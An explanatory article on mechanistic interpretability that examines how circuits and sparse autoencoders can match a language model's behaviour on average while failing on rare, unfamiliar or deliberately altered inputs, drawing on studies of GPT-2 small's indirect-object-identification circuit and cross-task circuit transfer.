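# Whether a model can be understood on some inputs and opaque on others

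## What it means to understand a model on an input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design a large language model's training, which sets the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine the model's behaviour. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and it is mostly unknown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

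Requiring an explanation to work on arbitrary inputs is a demanding standard. In practice, researchers develop an explanation on a chosen set of inputs and score it on a similar set, usually with an average. The same explanation may predict the model's behavior badly on inputs that are rare or absent in that set. A model can therefore be understood on some inputs and opaque on others, and a good average score does not show which inputs are which. This matters a great deal for safety, because the worrying inputs, such as an odd request or a prompt tuned by an attacker, are often rare or absent in test sets.

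### From text to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there, and this running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The *activations* are all the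 numbers the model computes along the way.

Since the components contribute by addition, the final logits are a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original vector. This is a large part of why analyzing the model one component at a time looks feasible. But what a late head adds depends on what earlier components added to the residual stream.

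A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French", often as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Single neurons make poor features because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

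To recover the directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. For an activation vector $a$, a common form is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat a$ towards $a$ and penalises large or numerous entries in $z$. The vector $z$ is much longer than $a$, but only a few of its entries are above zero on any one token. Each entry is a *latent*, which researchers label with the feature it seems to represent, and the difference $a - \hat a$ is the *reconstruction error*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that training does not single out one true dictionary, so an SAE proposes features that other tests must then confirm.

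A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. The most studied such task in language models is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers test a circuit by *ablation*, which means replacing the output of every component outside it with a neutral or borrowed value and checking whether the circuit alone still gives the model's answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the usual replacements, including zeros, the component's mean output over a set of inputs, and its output on another input. The mean and the borrowed output delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. For example, they remove the information about who gave flowers to whom but leave general grammar in place. So what a circuit has to explain depends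 on both the ablation and the inputs. Miller et al. compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

### Scoring an explanation

An explanation $E$ of a model $M$ is a simpler account of the model's computation, definite enough to predict what the model does on an input $x$. To get a prediction from a circuit, researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. With an SAE, they replace an activation $a$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat a$ and run the rest of the model. With a description in English, a reader sees the input and the description and guesses the output. The explanation must be simpler than the model because otherwise the whole network would count as an explanation of itself, which would predict perfectly but be useless.

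Four quantities then describe how well $E$ does:

- the mismatch on one input, $m(x) = d(M(x), E(x))$, where $d$ is some measure of difference (0 for the same answer and 1 for a different one, or the gap between two probabilities);
- the average mismatch over a distribution $D$ of inputs, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[m(x)]$;
- the worst case over a set $S$ of inputs, $\max_{x \in S} m(x)$;
- the *coverage*, $\Pr_{x \sim D}[m(x) \le \tau]$, which is the share of inputs on which the explanation matches the model within a tolerance $\tau$.

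*Faithfulness* is how closely the explanation's behaviour matches the model's under a stated measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines published measures for explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. Each measure specifies which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result in each, and how to combine the results, usually by taking the mean. Three well-known measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the measure needs to be stated.

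Work on model internals uses both averages and worst cases. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, compute how much the model's prediction loss on each text changes when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and then average over texts. This measure is fairly lenient, since the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and the two versions could disagree about every other token without changing the loss. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the worst case, accepting a circuit only if verification software proves that its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's at every point of a continuous region of inputs. They did this for standard vision networks, which are far smaller than a language model.

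An explanation can have a low average mismatch and high coverage but a high worst-case mismatch, as an invented example shows. A bank's model either approves a transfer or holds it for review. An analyst explains it with one rule: the model holds transfers above 10,000 euros and approves the rest. The rule agrees with the model on 990 of 1,000 test transfers. The other ten are payroll payments above 10,000 euros, and the model approves them all because it has an exception for payroll that the rule lacks. With mismatch scored as 0 or 1, the average mismatch is 0.01, coverage is 99%, and the worst-case mismatch is 1, the highest possible. Coverage is zero on the large payroll payments. If the analyst had checked only 50 of the transfers, picked at random, the chance of seeing no errors would have been about 60%.

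For the same model and the same rule, coverage drops to 60% at a payroll company where 40 in 100 transfers are large payroll payments. Coverage depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model and the explanation, so a coverage figure means little without the distribution it was measured on.

A low average mismatch limits how many inputs can have a large mismatch. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with a mismatch above $\tau$ is at most the average divided by $\tau$, so if the average is 0.01, the explanation is off by more than 0.5 on at most 2% of inputs. The average doesn't limit how badly the explanation fails on those inputs, or what they have in common.

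Superposition produces the same pattern without an invented special case. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a toy model that stores two features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A simple decoder reads a positive $h$ as the first feature, a negative $h$ as the second, and zero as neither. It is exactly right whenever at most one feature is on, but when both are on, $h$ is zero and the decoder wrongly returns "neither". At $p = 0.01$ this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder still accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. No decoder could distinguish "both" from "neither" using $h$ alone, because $h$ is zero in both cases.

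Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that every explanation will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They conclude that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, including by region of the input space or even by single input, instead of discarding a method at the first counterexample. The conclusion seems right, but the argument is slightly too strong if the question is only about outputs, because a network with redundant parts can have a much smaller explanation that always predicts its output correctly. Hadad et al. give an example of a toy network with six components that combine two binary inputs. Five of the components cancel out, so a circuit containing only the remaining one matches the network on all four possible inputs. Whether large language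 models have such explanations on any interesting task is an empirical question.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is best known for separating faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. An explanation must also be able to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise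 the model's weights, so they explain nothing about the model.

Matching the model's output on one input is weak evidence of understanding. For example, an analyst's rule might predict that a model will approve a payroll payment of 500 euros because the payment is small. The model does approve it, but because it is payroll. If the amount were 50,000 euros, the model would still approve the payment and the rule would wrongly predict that it wouldn't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds its test on this idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Shi and his co-authors ask for more in their ranking of claims about features, where a reconstruction that preserves the model's behaviour supports a weaker claim than an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Understanding a model on an input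 therefore requires predicting both what it does on that input and what it would do if the input or the activations were somewhat different.

### One input, a region, or all inputs

A *local* explanation is an account of the model's behaviour at one input and close to it. A *global* explanation is an account of its behaviour on all inputs. The standard local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It alters the input many times, records the model's output each time, and picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

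$$\mathcal{L}(M, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered inputs close to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ under those weights, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, such as the number of nonzero coefficients. Ribeiro and his co-authors write that a locally faithful explanation need not be globally faithful, but that a globally faithful one would also be locally faithful. The second claim is true if "globally faithful" means faithful in the worst case, but not if it means faithful on average. The bank rule, for example, is 99% right globally but always wrong near a large payroll payment.

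Circuits fall between the two, since a circuit usually explains the model's behaviour on a region, namely the sentences that pose one task. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a general definition that fits this case, in which an explanation on a region is a low-complexity model that closely approximates the network there. Sharkey and his co-authors trace the field's interest in such regions to the hypothesis that models generalise by reusing the same computation across many inputs. If this is true of a task, a mechanism that researchers find on a few dozen sentences should apply to the rest.

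### Rare, unfamiliar and altered inputs

Three kinds of input can be hard for an explanation. *Rare* inputs come from the same source as the inputs on which researchers built the explanation, but seldom turn up, like the ten payroll payments. More sampling will eventually find them. *Out-of-distribution* inputs come from another source. If the bank takes over a foreign competitor and transfers start to arrive in dollars, further tests on euro transfers will not show how well the rule works on dollar transfers. *Deliberately altered* inputs are ones that somebody has changed to get a certain result, for instance by typing "payroll" into the reference field of an ordinary transfer. Because that person chooses the change for its effect, what matters is the worst case over all the changes they could make, not how often such inputs appeared in past data. The categories overlap, since many altered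 inputs are also unlike anything in the test data.

Rare inputs may be harder to understand than their frequency alone suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* reports that in toy models of superposition, common and important features tend to get their own directions, while rare features share directions. The textbook also warns that preferring small explanations can add to the difficulty, because a minimal circuit may leave out parts that matter only on rare inputs, and a circuit that explains average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

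An explanation can be faithful to a model even where the model is wrong, because mismatch compares the explanation with the model, not with the truth. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The classifier would do badly on text from elsewhere, but an explanation that mentions the header words could still be faithful there and correctly predict the classifier's mistakes.

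### Silent and visible failure

Anyone who has an input can run the model and check whether the explanation predicted its output. For inputs that nobody has yet, it helps a great deal if the explanation states where it applies. The bank rule does not, and it gives a confident prediction for a large payroll payment with no sign that the prediction is unreliable. A more careful analyst might add "no prediction for payroll". If 30 of the 1,000 transfers are payroll, ten of them large, the amended rule makes 970 predictions, all of them correct. If a missing prediction counts as a mismatch, its coverage is 97%, compared with 99% for the original rule. The amended rule is still the better explanation for most safety purposes, because users can see where it does not apply.

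Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Nothing Else Matters* that a user who sees a LIME explanation cannot tell how far from the input it holds. They proposed using if-then rules instead, which state the conditions under which they apply. For a model that predicts income from census data, one rule is that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict a salary of at most $50,000. They use "coverage" for how often people think they can predict the model, and "precision" for how accurate those predictions are. Two rules covered 65% of the inputs in the census data, and two covered 81% in a set of hospital records, with high precision in both. The rules make no prediction on the remaining inputs.

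SAEs offer similar visible signs. Their reconstruction error can be measured on every input, and some methods keep it as a separate "error node", which Sharkey et al. describe as containing "everything else". Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal add a second check. They collect all the latents that rank among the strongest on a set of calibration texts, then count how many new texts need a latent from outside that pool. Their guarantee about the model's average loss treats each such text as a complete failure, with the largest possible loss difference. However, a text can have a small reconstruction error and use only latents from the pool even though the English label on one of those latents is wrong for that text. The reader then has a fluent but mistaken account of the computation, and neither check reveals the mistake.

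## Circuits that match the model on average but not on every input

Much of the evidence on how circuits fail on individual inputs comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit is for *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, Mary.

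Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They took one attention head at a time, replaced what it sends to later parts of the model with its value on a prompt about other people, and looked for the heads whose replacement most changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads. They argue that these carry out three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The main groups of heads are:

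- *Duplicate token heads*, which work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads* send the same signal by another route, with help from *previous token heads*.
- *S-inhibition heads*, which work at the end of the prompt. They read this signal and steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
- *Name mover heads*, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

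Two of the other ten heads are *negative name movers*, which make the right answer less likely. The remaining eight are *backup name movers*, which mostly take over when researchers disable the name movers. No step in this account uses the object or the place, so the circuit should work equally well whether John gives Mary flowers or a computer.

### What the average hides

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit with the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. They ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its mean over prompts that name three different people, so that no name repeats. If $\Delta_M(x)$ and $\Delta_C(x)$ are the logit differences of the model and the circuit on a prompt $x$, the score is

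$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_M(x)]} .$$

The model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, which gives 87%.

The score averages over prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other. The score is 100%, although the circuit is off by 4 on both prompts. So a high score doesn't guarantee a small average error per prompt, let alone a small worst-case error.

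A circuit can also score well while missing parts. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference, so on this measure it did no worse than the full circuit. To look for missing parts, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and compared the two again. Removing random sets of heads produced small differences between them, but a search for the worst set found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's average logit difference.

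Miller and colleagues computed the percentage separately for each prompt. The percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they urged researchers to also report the worst case.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme values are largely harmless. The percentage is calculated by dividing by the model's own effect on the prompt, so it becomes very large when that effect is close to zero. For one prompt about subject-verb agreement, the relative error was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew, which makes little sense as a measure of what the circuit leaves out. The raw gap between circuit and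 model tended to be smaller on the prompts with the worst percentages, and the same pattern held on IOI. This explains the outliers but probably not the spread among ordinary prompts, since the model's logit difference on a typical IOI prompt is well above zero. Comparing the two outputs directly avoids dividing by a number near zero.

### The worst pairs out of a million

Soon after Miller and colleagues called for worst-case results, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reported them for three published circuits, in what seems to be the first systematic test of this kind. The first was the IOI circuit. The second was for the *greater-than* task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third was for the *docstring* task, in which a four-layer model continues the documentation of a Python function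 with the name of the next parameter.

For each task they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and combined them into a million pairs. The circuit processes the ordinary prompt, while every connection outside it carries the value from the corrupted prompt. Their measure of mismatch is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities $p$ for the next token and the circuit's probabilities $q$:

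$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the circuit's predictions are identical to the model's. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 would mean the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7%, and a divergence of 14.6 would mean a probability of less than one in two million.

| Task | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, close pairing | Maximum, close pairing |
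|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The main results, under "any pairing", come from a harsh test in which a sentence about a basketball at a house could receive activations from a sentence about a drink in a garden. Earlier work had used closer pairs, which for IOI share the place and the object. With close pairs the IOI mean drops from 5.15 to 0.59, but the maximum is still 8.83, about 15 standard deviations above the mean. This is the clearer example of a circuit that does decently on average but very badly in the worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by pointing out that the three-step account never uses the place or the object, so swapping them should do no harm. That seems fair as a test of the account, but less so as a test of a circuit that researchers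 found with closer pairs.

The inputs on which the circuit does badly look ordinary. In the ten worst IOI pairs, the gift is a kiss or a necklace six times and a basketball four times. The model predicts the right person every time, while the circuit's top answer is "them" in eight of the ten. Across all the pairs, the circuit does especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", though it also does especially badly on some other objects and places. The two researchers guess that components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences and become active when romantic objects appear. They did not test this, and the dataset has only eight objects. The pattern is simpler in the ten worst close pairs they list, where the model always predicts the recipient and the circuit always predicts the giver.

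On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called `file`. In all seven, the circuit outputs "file", which is not one of the ordinary prompt's parameters. The activations from outside the circuit were evidently strong enough to determine the answer.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. Its worst inputs could also have been predicted. Only five two-digit endings are possible after 1694, whereas the corrupted prompts always use a year ending in 01, after which nearly every ending is possible. Activations borrowed from those prompts should therefore do the most damage on inputs like 1694. If both distributions were uniform over the permitted endings, the divergence for 1694 would be about 3, so this explanation accounts for which inputs are worst better than for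 how bad they are.

### How many inputs a bound needs

The next prompt could always be worse than the worst one so far. What a sample does support is a bound on a percentile, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for it. Let $x_p$ be the $p$-th percentile of the mismatch, meaning that a share $p$ of all inputs have a mismatch of at most $x_p$. Draw $n$ independent inputs, sort their mismatches from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $k = \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. Call it $\hat x_p$. Then

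$$\Pr(\hat x_p \ge x_p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} .$$

This is because $\hat x_p$ is too low only if at least $k$ of the $n$ inputs fall below the true percentile, and each input falls below it with probability $p$.

In one row of their table, bounding the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and $\varepsilon = 0.04$ takes 59 inputs. Here $k = \lceil 0.99 \times 59 \rceil = 59$, so the bound is the largest mismatch in the sample. It fails only if all 59 inputs come from the 95% with the smallest mismatches, which has probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. After testing 59 random prompts, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the circuit's coverage is at least 95% when the tolerance is set at the largest mismatch in the sample.

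That takes few inputs, but it leaves up to 5% of inputs without any bound. Another row, for 99.9% confidence about the 99.9th percentile, requires 31,236 inputs, and estimating even rarer outputs requires other methods. The inputs also have to be independent, and the million pairs are not, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts of each kind. Cautiously counting them as 1,000 samples gives about 92% confidence in a bound on the 95th percentile, with a margin of one percentage point.

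Only a proof can show that a circuit matches the model within a given tolerance on every input in a region. Hadad and colleagues compared circuits verified in this way with circuits checked only on samples, using small vision networks. All of the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the others did, depending on the dataset. For handwritten digits, the verified circuits were only slightly larger (about 16 neurons instead of 13), but each took around ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

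### Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

Random sampling treats all prompts alike, but people who want to diagnose a model care especially about the prompts it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. They split the prompts by whether the model's answer is right and measured how often the circuit picks the model's answer in each group:

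$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr[\hat y_C(x) = \hat y_M(x) \mid M \text{ is right}], \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr[\hat y_C(x) = \hat y_M(x) \mid M \text{ is wrong}] .$$

A circuit agrees with the model on a mistake only if it gives the same wrong answer. For IOI, the answer is whichever of the two names has the higher logit. GPT-2 small gave the wrong answer on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit alongside circuits found by three algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains an on-off switch for each connection. With mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes. The table shows the agreement on mistakes under three kinds of ablation.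 The "learned constants" are fixed values trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's.

| IOI circuit | Mean | Values from another prompt | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

On most of the prompts where GPT-2 small gives the wrong name, its circuit gives the right one. There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce a mistake answers correctly. All three algorithms were designed to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, so the circuit's success on these prompts does not come from rewarding right answers.

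Ablation can itself make a circuit outperform its model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the IOI prompts, so that both names repeat and the three-step account should fail. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72, which is 129% of the model's. With one more mention of Mary, the figure was 259%. The ablation had cut every path from the names into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John", so the circuit could only suppress "John", whatever the intact model would have done. Nainani and colleagues did not see this effect on standard IOI prompts, so it doesn't directly explain the missing mistakes there.

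### Why overall agreement stays near 98%

Mistakes on IOI are so rare that they hardly affect overall agreement. If the model's error rate is $e$, overall agreement is

$$A = (1-e)\,A_{\text{ok}} + e\,A_{\text{err}} .$$

On a separate test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 small made 225 mistakes, so $e$ is 0.87%. Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 25,605 of the 25,775 prompts it answered correctly (99.34%) and on 32 of the 225 mistakes (14.22%), for a total of 25,637 prompts, or 98.6%. If the circuit had reproduced none of the mistakes, overall agreement would still have been 98.5%. The trivial rule "always answer with the name that appears once" would reproduce none of them and still agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts, more than the circuit did.

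The model's error rate depends on what counts as a mistake. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that the model preferred the right one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) treats the right name as the expected next token, and GPT-2 small scores 79.7% on that measure. If a fifth of the prompts count as mistakes, a circuit that missed most of them could not come close to 98%.

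### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, and kept 63. On the 26,000 prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, but its agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. It matched 137 more of the model's mistakes and 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%.

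Two comparisons suggest that these particular heads matter. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the giver's name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%. The loss of correct answers from adding these heads was somewhat higher on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, at 0.85 percentage points, above the researchers' limit of half a point.

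Many of the recovered mistakes depend on the object word. Some of the restored heads carry information about it, which changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made 120 of the 137 recovered mistakes. When they replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what they would read from "snack", the output was again the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. A second route starts at the recipient's name, where five first-layer heads alter how later heads retrieve it. Transferring that change alone produced 35 of the mistakes.

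The earlier results for kisses and necklaces, which used a different ablation and prompts that the model gets right, had already suggested that the object matters. The three-step account has no role for the object, which is probably one of its gaps. But the original circuit has 26 heads, each at one position, so the repair's 63 additions more than triple its size to account for fewer than 1% of prompts. It is also unclear which property of the object matters.

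### How much depends on the test

When a model makes a mistake, its top two answers tend to have similar scores, and a small disturbance can flip a close decision, right or wrong. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a prompt that the model answered correctly and on which its top two answers were about equally far apart. On IOI, the gap in agreement between correct answers and mistakes remained under every ablation. With mean ablation, for example, the original circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched prompts it answered correctly and 14.8% of the mistakes.

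On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, matching often shrank the gap. One circuit keeps 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On the harder ARC questions, it agreed with the model on 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, lower than its 54.9% on the mistakes. That circuit seems to be bad at close calls in general. The gap persisted elsewhere, and the rarity of mistakes doesn't explain all of it. Google's Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the harder questions used to build its circuits, but its circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers on the test questions and only 54.4% of the mistakes.

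Some circuits reproduce the model's mistakes well. On the docstring task, where the model is wrong about 35% of the time, the EAP-IG circuit with mean ablation matched 69.4% of the mistakes and 65.6% of the correct answers. But the gap between the two rates can also be small because a circuit matches correct answers poorly. For the hand-built docstring circuit, switching from mean ablation to values from another prompt cut the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in ACDC's search on IOI, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

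A circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the IOI circuit, but Miller and colleagues rescored it under several reasonable methods and got some results above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score, as did averaging over more prompts to compute the replacement values, while taking those values from another prompt lowered it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those the algorithm had selected, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

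Miller and colleagues give the example of a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When researchers ablate the whole model with mean values, it is right about a third of the time, no better than chance. When they instead use values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the ablated parts push the output towards that other sport, and both the ablated model and the circuit score 0%.

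Figures for mistakes also depend on the ablation. The 26 IOI heads miss 85% of the model's errors under mean ablation, but 59% when the ablated heads take their values from another prompt. The direction of the IOI result is much more robust than its size. Under all three kinds of ablation, Wang and colleagues' original circuit and the ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits all agreed with the model less often on its mistakes than on its correct answers. The gap was at least 46 percentage points before matching and at least 21 points after it.

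## Whether different inputs to one task use different mechanisms

A circuit may fail on some inputs because the model handles them differently. If GPT-2 small used one method for most IOI sentences and another for the rest, a circuit for the common method could match the model well on average and still be useless on the remaining sentences. We would then need a second explanation rather than a larger version of the first, but the usual way of finding circuits can't reveal this.

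### How averaging yields a single circuit

Automated methods such as EAP-IG score every connection in the model on every example, estimating how much the connection matters to the answer. If $s(e; x_i)$ is the score of connection $e$ on example $x_i$, the method computes the average

$$\bar s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

and keeps the top-ranked connections, usually as few as it takes to reach a target faithfulness. The output is one circuit, however different the examples are.

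Averaging each connection's score over examples can merge two common mechanisms into one circuit and leave out a rare one. Suppose a model uses connection $a$ on half of the examples and connection $b$ on the other half, and each connection scores 1 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.5, so both enter the circuit, but the circuit doesn't show that the model never needs both on the same example. If the model instead uses $b$ on only 2% of examples, $b$ averages 0.02 and may rank below connections that help a little on every example.

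Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced such a merger on purpose. They used four tasks: IOI, addition, *entity binding* (naming the object in a given box, after a list of which object is in which box) and *sequence completion* (continuing a list of words that appeared earlier in the prompt). They found circuits for each task alone and for half-and-half mixtures of two tasks, always keeping 5% of the model's connections. Their faithfulness score is

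$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a negative score is worse than ablating everything.

| Model | Circuit found on | Score on first task | Score on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
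| Llama 3.1 8B | Addition (first task) | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Entity binding (second task) | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI (first task) | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 small | Sequence completion (second task) | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 small | Mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The single-task circuits do badly on each other's tasks, but each mixture circuit does at least as well on both tasks as the circuits made for them. In the Llama mixture circuit, 28% of the connections also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit looks like two mechanisms side by side, but its faithfulness score doesn't show this. Its size probably helps it contain both, since Llama 3.1 8B has about a million connections and a circuit with 5% of them can have about 50,000.

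Mixing tasks doesn't always produce a merged circuit. With EAP, a cruder relative of EAP-IG, the Llama mixture circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition.

### Circuits that do not transfer within a task

Nobody expects addition and entity binding to share a mechanism. The harder case is a single task, and for this Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. They then compared pairs of variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence, the order of the names, or which box the prompt asks about. For variants $i$ and $j$, they ran the circuit from $i$ on the prompts of $j$ and computed the shortfall

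$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) ,$$

which is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the one made for those prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. This is a *cross-condition transfer test*. Across three models it covered 136 pairs.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
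|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

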